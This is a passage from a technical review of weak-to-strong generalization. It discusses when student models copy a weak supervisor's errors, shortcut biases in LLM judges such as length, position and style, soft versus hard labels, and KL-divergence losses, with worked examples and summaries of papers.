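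Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the opposite order. They trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers on 40,000 problems, 5% of which had wrong answers that differed from the correct sum in every digit. By training step 4,000, the model gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen those answers. It began to memorise the wrong labels only after step 5,000, and eventually reproduced almost all of them.

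The same order appeared in questions that require combining two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", though accuracy on the mislabelled questions never reached 100% there. Size affected memorisation in this study too. On the addition task, a model with 4 layers and a width of 256 memorised all the wrong labels, while one with 8 layers and a width of 128 did not.

| | Liu and Lu | Du and colleagues |
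|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Addition of four-digit numbers |
| Network | Two layers | Transformer with four layers |
| How the network receives a number | As a single symbol | As separate digits |
| Answer scored | The whole answer | The first digit |
| Training problems | About 6,400 | 40,000 |
| Problems in each update | All of them | 2,048 |
| What the network learned first | Individual labels, wrong ones slightly ahead | The rule for addition |

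Liu and Lu attribute their result partly to using the whole training set in every update. They found that the first updates reduced the loss more per example on wrong labels than on correct ones. This advantage builds up when every update includes the same wrong labels. Smaller batches contain different wrong labels each time, and an update that helps the network memorise one set generally doesn't help it memorise the next.

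The tasks themselves probably contribute too. In modular addition, a network that receives each number as a separate symbol can initially recognise two problems as similar only if they share a number in the same position, but such problems have different answers. Suppose 3 + 4 is wrongly labelled 9. The similar problems 3 + 6 and 5 + 4 have the correct answer 9, while no other correctly labelled problem with a 3 on the left or a 4 on the right has the answer 7. Learning these similar problems therefore favours the wrong label. This would also explain why wrong labels lost some of their lead as noise increased, since fewer similar problems then had correct labels.

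In four-digit addition, similar problems usually have answers with the same first digit. For example, the sums 3012 + 2473 and 3015 + 2471 both begin with 5. As with the ten reviews, the network can learn what the correct labels have in common long before it memorises the exceptions.

Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the effect of each one is uncertain. Du and colleagues name grokking as a case where the rule doesn't come first.

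Liu and Lu also report an early lead for wrong labels on MNIST, but this is weak evidence. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one update. A network that gives the correct digit only 2.9% of the time gives one of the nine wrong digits the other 97.1% of the time, so it would match about 10.8% of random wrong labels by chance. After the second update, the network matched 46% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones.

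Most weak-to-strong experiments are closer to Du and colleagues' design, because they fine-tune transformers in small batches on tasks where similar inputs often have the same answer. The students are also pretrained, so they start with useful features. We therefore expect them to learn the general pattern in the labels before they memorise isolated mistakes.

### Why memorised labels need not affect new inputs

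A network can memorise a wrong label without changing its answers on other inputs. Suppose an eleventh review has a similarity of 0.9 with each of the ten in the earlier example. The network's output for this review rises to about 0.79 and stays there, even after the network has memorised the wrong label. The slow updates that separate the mislabelled review from the other nine have effects on the new review that cancel out.

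Du and colleagues found that their models memorised wrong answers by building on the calculation of the right ones. Even after memorisation, the researchers could often read the correct first digit from a middle layer of the network, and the wrong digit replaced it only near the end. When they replaced the neuron activity in the later layers with activity recorded before memorisation, the model lost much of its ability to reproduce wrong labels, and its accuracy on new problems returned to 100%.

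In Liu and Lu's study of modular addition, among networks large enough to fit every wrong label, larger ones generally did better on new problems. With 80% of the labels wrong, the networks answered new problems poorly, but their weights still contained the rule. The solution to modular addition uses repeating wave patterns, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, accuracy on new problems became nearly perfect.

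Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student can fit every weak label and still correct its supervisor's errors. Overfitting is benign if fitting the training labels perfectly does little or no harm on new inputs. Their supervisor and student are both linear classifiers. The student has all the supervisor's features and more, so it could imitate the supervisor exactly.

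The correct label depends on one feature, the true feature. In the student, it is one of a few prominent features, which vary widely between inputs. The student also has a very large number of minor features that vary much less, and it has more features than there are weak labels. The true feature is less prominent in the supervisor, whose accuracy is close to 50%.

1. The supervisor trains on a small set of correct labels. It gives the true feature a little weight, but other features have much more influence on its answers. Its labels are therefore only slightly more often right than wrong.
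2. The student looks for the smallest weights that fit every weak label exactly. Gradient descent finds this solution in a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero.
3. A prominent feature can change the student's output a lot with a small weight. The weak but consistent relationship between the labels and the true feature therefore has a large effect on what the student learns.
4. To fit the labels that the true feature doesn't explain, the student spreads tiny weights over the many minor features. On the training examples, these weights combine to give exactly the required labels.
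5. On a new input, the minor features take different values and their contributions mostly cancel. The true feature still has its full effect.

Wu and Sahai divide the student's output on a new input into two independent parts. The survival, S, is the strength of the true feature in the output, and the contamination, C, is the strength of everything else. The student's accuracy is then:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(S/C)/π

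If S and C are equal, the student is right 75% of the time. Its accuracy rises to about 97% if S is ten times C and falls to 53% if S is a tenth of C. Wu and Sahai prove that if the number of weak labels is above a certain threshold, the student's accuracy approaches 100% as the problem grows, even though the supervisor's approaches 50%. Below the threshold, the student's accuracy also approaches 50%.

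Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the supervisor once the labels far outnumber the student's features, because the student can no longer spread the supervisor's mistakes over unused features. This agrees with the projection formula, in which a student with unlimited labels reproduces any supervisor it can represent. They also expect imitation with fewer labels if the supervisor's mistakes depend on a feature that is moderately prominent for the student, but they haven't proved either prediction.

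The proof assumes idealised data, in which the features are normally distributed and the correct label depends on a single prominent feature. Memorising wrong labels often does more harm in practice. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, their networks still fitted every label, but accuracy on new images fell steadily. Du and colleagues studied data with at most 10% wrong labels and expect generalisation to collapse eventually as that share increases.

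### A fall in accuracy during the first pass

Memorisation usually takes repetition. In Du and colleagues' addition task, the model had seen each wrong label about 250 times before it began to give the wrong answers. A student sees each example only once during its first pass over a dataset. If its accuracy on new inputs falls during that pass, as Burns and colleagues sometimes observed, memorising repeated examples can't be the cause.

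The supervisor's error function does repeat during the first pass. If the supervisor ignores negation, each batch can contain new reviews mislabelled in the same way, and the student can learn the pattern as quickly as when all ten similar reviews had wrong labels. An early fall therefore suggests that the student has learned the error function.

However, a model can retain something from a single exposure. Tirumala and colleagues trained language models once on a batch of held-out text and then continued with the usual training data. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly, then levelled off, and it stayed higher for larger models. Part of this difference is probably because larger models predict any text better. Remembering individual examples would lower a student's test accuracy only if the memories also affected its answers to other inputs.

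Accuracy can also fall early for other reasons. The dataset may contain near-duplicates, so that the student sees some examples several times in one pass, or the learning rate may be too high. Researchers can check for both by training the same student on the same inputs in the same order, first with ground-truth labels and then with random errors at the supervisor's error rate. If the learning rate is too high, accuracy should fall in the ground-truth run too. If the student is memorising near-duplicates, accuracy should also fall in the run with random errors. If accuracy falls only with the supervisor's own labels, the student has most likely learned the supervisor's error function.

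## Shortcuts behind the supervisor's labels

A shortcut is an easy cue, such as length, that correlates with the correct label in the training data but isn't what the label is about. A supervisor that relies on a shortcut can score well on data like its training data. When it labels different data for a student, it still follows the cue, so its labels tend to be wrong where the cue is misleading. These mistakes are systematic and among the easiest for a student to learn.

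### A supervisor that prefers longer answers

Suppose a small model learns to choose the better of two answers to a question. In its training data, the longer answer is better in 80% of the pairs. In 30% of the pairs, the difference in quality is large enough for the model to recognise from the content. In the other 70% it isn't, and the model's best guess is the longer answer. If length is equally reliable in both kinds of pair, the model's overall accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. Without the shortcut, it would have to guess at random on the difficult pairs, and its overall accuracy would be only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. Training therefore favours the shortcut, and a test on held-out pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal a problem.

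The model then becomes the supervisor and labels new pairs for a student. These come from another source, where the longer answer is better only half the time. The supervisor still chooses the longer answer whenever it can't judge the content, so its accuracy falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. Out of 100 pairs:

| | Longer answer is better | Longer answer is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor chooses the longer answer | 50 | 35 |
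| Supervisor chooses the shorter answer | 0 | 15 |

All 35 of the supervisor's mistakes are on pairs where the longer answer is worse, and it mislabels 70% of those pairs. A student that averages over similar pairs would learn the wrong label for them.

A student that always picked the better answer would match 65 of the 100 labels. A student that always picked the longer answer would match 85 and so have a lower training loss, but it would be right only half the time, which is worse than its supervisor. A student that also learned which pairs the supervisor can judge by content would match all 100 labels and be right 65% of the time.

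The student needs very little data to find the shortcut. Picking the longer answer and picking the better answer give different results only when the longer answer is worse, and the labels favour the longer answer in 70% of those pairs. With 25 such pairs, there is about a 98% chance that most of the labels favour length, so roughly 50 labelled pairs would be enough. A pretrained student probably already represents length, and every wrong label pushes it to give length more weight. This fits OpenAI's finding that students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned the supervisor's real errors.

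The length rule's lead over the quality rule also depends on the mix of pairs in the student's data. Let u be the share of pairs in which the longer answer is worse. The supervisor labels 70% of these pairs wrong and 30% right, so the length rule matches more labels than the quality rule by 0.7u − 0.3u = 0.4u. This lead is 8 percentage points if u is 20%, as in the supervisor's own training data, and 20 points if u is 50%.

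Balancing the data, by adding examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, is a common remedy for shortcuts. It works when the labels are correct, because each added example trains the student not to rely on the shortcut. Here the supervisor gives most of these examples the wrong label that the shortcut predicts, so adding more of them reinforces the shortcut.

### When the supervisor's and student's data differ

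*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how such mismatches affect the student. One example is telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. Photographs that fit the pattern form the majority group, and exceptions, such as a cow in a desert, form the minority group. In the example with longer answers, the minority group makes up 20% of the supervisor's data and 50% of the student's.

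The theory covers linear models that predict a numerical score from pretrained features. Core features, such as the shape of the animal, determine the correct score. Group features indicate whether the background is typical. The supervisor's representation contains the core features and also the products of core features and group features. The student's representation contains fewer of these products.

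Both models can represent the correct scores exactly. With unlimited correct labels, the supervisor would give the products no weight. Its errors come from having only a limited number of noisy labels, and they reach the student in three steps.

1. Because of the products, the weight that the supervisor effectively gives to a core feature depends on the background. This weight is most accurate for the average background in the supervisor's training data, and less accurate for backgrounds further from that average.
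2. In the simplest case, the student's group features have nothing in common with the supervisor's. The student then can't reproduce the dependence on background and learns a single weight for each core feature.
3. That weight is the supervisor's effective weight at the average background in the student's data. If both datasets have the same mix of groups, this is the point where the supervisor is most accurate.

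With plenty of weak labels, the errors in this simplest case are:

supervisor's error = c × [k + D(t − s)²]

student's error = c × [1 + D(u − s)²]

Here s, u and t are the minority group's shares of the supervisor's data, the student's data and the test data. D measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's features, and k is one more than the number of group features the supervisor uses. The factor c grows with the noise in the supervisor's training labels and shrinks as the number of labels increases.

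The student always beats its supervisor if u equals s, but may not if they differ, no matter how many weak labels it has. For example, suppose the minority share is 40% in the supervisor's data, 10% in the student's and 50% in the test. The group imbalance then adds 0.01D to the supervisor's bracket and 0.09D to the student's, so the student does worse than its supervisor if D is larger than 12.5 × (k − 1).

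In the example, the shares are 20% for the supervisor and 50% for both the student and the test, so the imbalance adds 0.09D to both brackets. The student still wins because 1 is smaller than k, but it would have done better with a minority share of 20%, which would have removed the 0.09D from its bracket.

If the two models represent the groups in similar ways, the student can reproduce some of the supervisor's dependence on background, and the student's advantage shrinks. The best value of u can also move away from s. In simulations with 2,048 core features, the results closely matched the formulas.

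The theory describes a milder problem than having a supervisor that can't judge content. More correct labels would fix the supervisor in the theory, but the supervisor that prefers longer answers would still use length on the difficult pairs because it has no better way to judge them.

### Tests on images with misleading cues

Liu, Dong and Lei then tested the prediction on four image datasets.

| Dataset | What usually goes together | Minority share in the original data |
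|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds with water, landbirds with land | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young faces with women, old faces with men | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cats with indoor scenes, dogs with outdoor scenes | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object with their usual backgrounds | 0% |

The original Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 on land. The test sets are balanced, so a model can't score well by relying on the background.

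The supervisors and students came from five pretrained vision models, including ResNet-18, CLIP and DINOv2. In each pair, the student was the model with the higher accuracy on the dataset. The experimenters kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only the final classification layer.

When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students' average gain over the supervisor grew as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from the original imbalanced data, the average gain was positive on all four datasets if the student's data had the same imbalance, but it fell as the student's data became more balanced. Accuracy on the worst group followed the same pattern in the three datasets where that group was clearly defined.

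These results agree with the theory and with the calculation for longer answers. However, they don't show how many of the supervisor's mistakes the students repeated, only how much accuracy the students gained. They also don't isolate the effect of size, because the five models differ in design and pretraining too.

As a remedy, Liu, Dong and Lei train the student a second time. After the usual training on weak labels, they keep only the examples on which the student is most confident. They then retrain it on the weak labels for those examples with a different loss:

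loss = (1 − probability of the weak label^q) / q

The setting q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the new loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which penalises the student heavily for giving a label a very low probability. If the student gives the weak label a probability of 1%, for example, cross-entropy is 4.6, while the new loss with q = 0.7 is 1.4. A wrong label that the student rates as very unlikely therefore has less influence than it would under cross-entropy.

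Selecting confident examples also tends to remove members of the minority group. If a supervisor trained on imbalanced data has labelled balanced data, the selection brings the group proportions in the student's training data closer to those in the supervisor's. The method doesn't require group labels.

Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds rose by 21%. All three failures occurred with an imbalanced supervisor and balanced student data.

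In that setting, the selection step mattered more than the loss. Using all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1 point. The two steps were closer in importance with a balanced supervisor and imbalanced student data.

### Preferences for length, position and style

Language models now often judge other models' answers, and developers use the verdicts as training labels. Judges differ in which shortcuts they use. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on answers padded with filler. Three favoured the longer version, one favoured the shorter version and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

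Preferences for position vary just as much. *BayesJudge* (2026) presented pairs of summaries in both orders. When the order affected the verdict, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second 794 times and the one shown first once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

Whether a student can inherit a judge's preference depends on the information it is given. A chatbot trained to write answers isn't given the order in which the judge read them, so if that order was random, the judge's preference for the second answer adds random error to the chatbot's training labels. A student trained as a judge is given the order and can copy the preference. Length and style are present in the answers, so both students can copy preferences for them. *JudgeLM* (2023) reported that its fine-tuned judges favoured the first answer, but showing that they inherited this preference would require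 comparing them with judges trained on differently labelled data.

The clearest test of whether students inherit a supervisor's bias concerns style. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Mistral-7B as judges on verdicts and written feedback from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They then tested the copies on pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer and another model had written a better one. The table shows how often each copy chose the better answer.

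| Training questions | Verdicts used | Student of GPT-3.5 | Student of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ | All | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| AutoJ | Only those on which both supervisors agreed | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection | All | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection | Only those on which both supervisors agreed | 32.0% | 24.7% |

GPT-4's student did worse in every row of the table, although it was the better judge on ordinary test questions. In a case study, GPT-4's feedback praised features typical of its own answers, such as depth and extensive citations. The student rewarded similar features and overlooked that an answer was irrelevant to the question.

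GPT-3.5's student serves as a control. It also chose the flawed answer most of the time, so most of the failures don't depend on having GPT-4 as the supervisor. GPT-4's student chose the flawed answer 5 to 9 percentage points more often. Much of that gap remained when both students trained on identical verdicts, so the written feedback must pass on some of the preference for flawed answers. It is unclear how much the verdicts add, because removing the examples on which the supervisors disagreed narrowed the gap on AutoJ but widened it slightly on Preference Collection.

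The evidence on length is less direct. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a student trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained to prefer whichever answer came from the larger model. The paper suggests that GPT-4o's preference for longer answers is the likely cause.

A student can also follow a shortcut more consistently than its labels do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models trained on the same preference data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers had a list-like structure, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. The paper then tested the models on answers rewritten to change mainly their structure, and the models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. The two sets of pairs aren't directly comparable, but we would expect some amplification,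 because a model with no other information gets the most labels right by always following a cue that is right 65.5% of the time.

Some of this preference was reasonable, since people often liked the structured versions too. The models disagreed with people far more about jargon and vagueness, choosing against the human majority more than half the time. Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse reduced disagreement across all five features from 39.4% to 32.5%.

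Judges can also pass on preferences through cues that people are unlikely to check. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) instructed a judge to love a particular animal and had it compare sequences of numbers written by a neutral student. Training the student on the judge's choices made it more likely to name that animal as its favourite, and training it on the reversed choices made it less likely to.

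In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) traced a similar effect to surface features. Their judges scored invented words or numbers. They favoured words that shared letters with their animal's name, and larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. The students' preferences moved in the judge's direction in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, usually by a small amount. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. A shortcut in the labels therefore changes this hidden preference only if the outputs it favours are linked to that preference inside the student.

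None of these studies varied the student's size while keeping the same judge, so they don't show whether larger students inherit more of its errors. The nearest comparison is in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models, including two trained by the same procedure with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models had to rank a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one. When the researchers padded the correct solution from about 171 words to 477, an older model ranked it first more often, while several newer ones did so less often.

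The newer models penalised longer answers, probably because developers had curated the training data to remove the more familiar preference for them. Fein and colleagues didn't trace these preferences to a particular judge's labels, so the question about size is still unanswered.

Results differ in ordinary distillation, where a large model teaches a smaller one. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that the smaller students relied on misleading cues more than their teachers did. A weak student may have little to learn from except these cues, because it lacks the good features for the real task that a strong student may have.

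### Where the copying sits in the network

A student that answers by a shortcut may still represent the right concept internally. Suppose its last layer takes a weighted sum of two features, one for quality and one for length. Each is +1 if it favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. After training on the supervisor's labels, quality has a weight of 1 and length a weight of 2. If the first answer is longer but worse, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, so the student chooses it. If the weight on length were 0, the total would be −1 and the student would choose correctly, with the same features.

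Burns and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden knowledge with linear probes on the features just before a model's output. On a selection of their language tasks, they compared three ways of using ground truth:

| Model | How it used ground truth | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Trained a probe on its features | 72% |
| Model fine-tuned on weak labels | Trained a probe on its features | 78% |
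| Pretrained model | Fine-tuned the whole model | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels, errors included, made the correct answers easier to read from the student's features and closed 60% of the gap between the first and last rows. After this fine-tuning, the probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers.

This suggests that part of the copying happens in the last step, where the network turns its features into an answer. The rest of the network had become more useful for the real task, even though the output reproduced some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues connect this to a 2023 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but still represented the intended concept well.

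The image experiments by Liu, Dong and Lei show that a student can copy its supervisor's systematic errors even when only its final layer is trained. The students' features never changed, so whatever they learned from the supervisor's labels was in that layer's weights.

Some shortcuts correspond to a single direction in a network's features. Fein and colleagues found one for length by subtracting a reward model's average features for concise correct answers from those for padded ones. Removing that direction from the features greatly reduced the penalty for length without harming accuracy on concise answers. The same method corrected preferences about position, but not the preference for the style of particular models, which seems to be more entangled with other features.

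Pretraining may determine how much of the right concept a strong student can recover. Yao and colleagues tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two families of language models. Weak-to-strong training worked better on checkpoints that represented concepts more linearly, but this is a correlation, and other abilities also improve during pretraining.

The probe result doesn't show that all the copying happens in the last layer. A gap of 4 points remained between the probe and full fine-tuning on ground truth, and the supervisor's errors may have shaped the earlier layers too. The probe also had an advantage over the student, because it learned from correct labels. A more direct test would compare the probe's answers with the student's on the questions that only the supervisor gets wrong. If the copying happens in the last layer, the probe should repeat far fewer of those mistakes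 than the student does.

If so, developers could fine-tune a student on many weak labels and then retrain only its last layer on a small set of correctly labeled examples. That set would have to include examples where the shortcut fails. If the longer answer were better in every example in that set, the new last layer could rely on length just as the old one did.

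## Soft and hard labels

A trained supervisor computes a probability for each possible answer. Researchers can train the student on all these probabilities, which make up a soft label, or only on the most probable answer, which is a hard label. A soft label has less influence on the student when the supervisor is unsure, but it also contains much more information about how the supervisor decides.

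### How each label enters the loss

On a two-answer task, let q be the label's probability for "negative" and p the student's. The cross-entropy for one review is:

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

With a soft label, q is the supervisor's probability, while a hard label makes q either 0 or 1, so only one of the two terms remains.

Suppose the supervisor gives the positive review "no complaints here" a probability of 0.55 for "negative". The hard label is then "negative", and the loss keeps falling as p, the student's probability for "negative", approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at p = 0.55, which is barely a mistake. Each training step moves the student's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), in proportion to q − p, where q is the label's probability for "negative". For an undecided student, with p at 0.5, q − p is 0.5 with the hard label and 0.05 with the soft one, so the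 soft label pulls the student toward the wrong answer a tenth as strongly.

Soft and hard labels can lead a student to different answers when it treats similar inputs alike. Suppose a student has to give the same probability of "negative" to three positive reviews. Its loss is lowest when that probability is the average of the three labels. If the supervisor's probabilities of "negative" are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, the soft labels average 0.40 and the student correctly answers "positive". Rounded to hard labels, they become 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67, and the student wrongly answers "negative".

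Soft labels do worse than hard labels if the supervisor is confident about its mistakes. Suppose the correct answer is "positive", and the supervisor's three soft labels give "negative" probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.95. The average is 0.58, so a student that learns the average answers "negative". Two of the three hard labels would be "positive", so a student that learns the majority label would answer correctly.

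### Recovering the supervisor from its probabilities

The extra information in soft labels is easiest to see with a logistic supervisor, which takes a weighted sum of d features and converts it to a probability:

log(q / (1 − q)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

Each soft label gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant b. d + 1 soft labels determine them all if the inputs are in general position, meaning that none of the equations follows from the others.

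For example, a supervisor might use two features, whether a review contains a complaint word and whether it contains a negation.

| Review | Complaint word | Negation | Probability of "negative" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Works well" | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | −1 |
| "Several complaints" | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| "Not expensive" | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | −1 |

The three rows give b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, so the supervisor ignores negation. A student with these weights gives "no complaints here" a 0.73 probability of being "negative", as the supervisor would. It has learned the supervisor's mistake from three correct labels, so removing the wrong labels from its training data would not have prevented this.

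The hard labels for the same reviews give only three inequalities: b < 0, b + w₁ > 0 and b + w₂ < 0. The supervisor's weights satisfy them, but so do b = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −3, which correctly classify "no complaints here" as positive. More hard labels narrow the range of possible weights but never fix their overall scale, because doubling every weight changes no answer. A student can copy the supervisor's mistakes without knowing the scale.

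A standard result in learning theory is that if a linear classifier with d features fits the supervisor's hard labels on n random inputs, it disagrees with the supervisor on roughly d/n of new inputs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features, reducing disagreement to 1% therefore takes on the order of 100,000 hard labels, while 1,001 exact soft labels are enough for a perfect copy.

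This comparison assumes that the student has the supervisor's features and receives unrounded probabilities. A real student has different features and can copy only the part of the supervisor's error that its own features can represent. Real supervisors are also not logistic models with a known list of features, so there is no simple way to calculate how many labels would be enough.

Neural networks can learn a surprising amount from soft labels. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teacher networks memorised a set of inputs with random labels. Students then trained on their teacher's soft labels for some of the inputs, and predicted the memorised labels of the rest better than chance. Hard labels could not have helped, because the random label of one input has no relation to the label of another. A student might learn a supervisor's accidental errors, which follow no simple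 pattern, in the same way.

### How closely students match their teachers

In knowledge distillation, the student trains to reproduce a teacher's soft labels. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measures how closely students match their teachers, which is called fidelity, and distinguishes this from the students' accuracy.

Fidelity was high in an easy case. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, and it was about 85% accurate. A student with the same architecture, trained on the teacher's soft labels for several hundred thousand images, gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test images.

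Agreement between student and teacher was much lower on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The two again had the same design, so the student could have matched the teacher perfectly, but they agreed on fewer than 80% of test images even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding more increased agreement and lowered the student's accuracy towards the teacher's.

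The best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement between the student and a teacher made of five networks. Students trained to imitate a different teacher often agreed with this one almost as much, so most of the agreement didn't come from copying this teacher.

The main obstacle to matching the teacher was optimisation. With a smaller network, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 epochs, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues also started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 37.5% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, agreement rose to nearly 100%, but with 25% or less, training settled on a worse solution. Making the student larger had very little effect on agreement.

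These students started from random weights, while students in weak-to-strong experiments are pretrained. Burns and colleagues still cite the result as related to their own finding that larger students matched fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. They saw the same trend when they measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of by chosen answers.

### Both kinds of label in weak-to-strong experiments

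Weak-to-strong experiments have not shown whether soft or hard labels lead to more copying of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for language tasks and reward modelling and hard labels for chess, so the effect of label type can't be separated from differences between the tasks. Wu and Sahai used hard labels in their proof that a student can fit every weak label and still correct its supervisor. A clean test would train the same student separately on soft and hard labels from the same supervisor and compare the error-copying rates.

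Research on pseudo-labelling, where a model's predictions serve as labels for unlabelled data, is also divided. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), hard labels are the dominant choice. Soft labels gave better results in some studies, but they produce weaker gradients, which can be a problem for larger models.

The label type also affects how the confidence loss works. This loss replaces the weak label with a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

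target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose α is 0.5 and the student classifies "no complaints here" as positive. With a soft label of 0.55 for "negative", the target for that class is 0.275, which supports the student's answer. With a hard label of "negative", the target is 0.5, which supports neither answer. Burns and colleagues raised α to 0.75 for the largest students, which would lower the targets to about 0.14 with the soft label and 0.25 with the hard label.

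EleutherAI tested this loss on soft labels, with an 8-billion-parameter student and a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. The loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. A version that used the student's probabilities without rounding them was not convincingly better than cross-entropy either.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

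The choice of loss determines how much influence a confident label has. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on their order:

forward KL = sum over answers of supervisor × log(supervisor / student)

reverse KL = sum over answers of student × log(student / supervisor)

Forward KL equals cross-entropy minus the supervisor's entropy, a measure of the supervisor's uncertainty. Training the student doesn't change that entropy, so minimizing forward KL is the same as ordinary cross-entropy training on soft labels.

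Both divergences are zero when the student matches the supervisor exactly, so they lead to different results only when the student can't. If the student must give several inputs the same probability, forward KL is lowest at the average of the supervisor's probabilities. Reverse KL is lowest at the probability whose log-odds are the average of the supervisor's log-odds, which gives near-certain labels more weight. The table shows what a student would learn from three positive reviews. A value above 0.5 is a mistake.

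| Supervisor's probabilities for "negative" | Hard labels | Soft labels, forward KL | Soft labels, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Reverse KL corrects the mistakes in the second row because the one correct label is nearly certain. In the third row, the nearly certain label is wrong, and only reverse KL leads the student to copy it.

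Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue for training the student with reverse KL instead of forward KL. In ordinary distillation, a strong teacher's small probabilities are informative. For a picture of a cat, the teacher might give "tiger" a higher probability than "dog" because a tiger is more like a cat. A weak supervisor's small probabilities may be mostly noise. Forward KL makes the student reproduce them, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the answers the supervisor is confident about.

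They also prove a guarantee for reverse KL. If the functions the student can represent form a convex set that includes the target, then:

KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, supervisor) − KL(student, supervisor)

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree, as in the earlier result for squared error. The convexity condition is a serious restriction because classifiers that convert their outputs to probabilities in the usual way generally don't meet it.

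In experiments with GPT-2 models of different sizes, students learned to predict which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless. Students trained with reverse KL were more accurate than those trained with forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and data. Each question had only two possible answers, so the experiments don't test the argument about cats and tigers. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases, as the third row of the table illustrates.

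Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove the convexity condition. Bregman divergences are a family of error measures that includes both squared error and KL divergence. For any of them, averaging over the randomness in training both models gives:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + ε

The remainder, ε, is zero if the student's predictions equal a suitable average over all the supervisors that could have produced it. Such a student has dropped whatever was peculiar to its own supervisor. In a simplified linear model with fewer weak labels than the supervisor has features, ε approaches zero as the student becomes very large. Xu and colleagues approximated the ideal average by combining the predictions of several supervisors trained on separate data. Students trained on the combined labels had a lower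 test loss, mostly because their variance fell. But their bias was much larger than their variance, so most of the error remained.

For cross-entropy, the theory favours students whose own predictions are confident, which fits the success of the confidence loss. It also favours reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor:

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

For a fixed supervisor label q, reverse cross-entropy is linear in the student's probability p, so the loss is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the supervisor's preferred answer. A soft label therefore acts as a hard label weighted by the size of its log-odds. The weight is 0.2 for a label of 0.55 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99.

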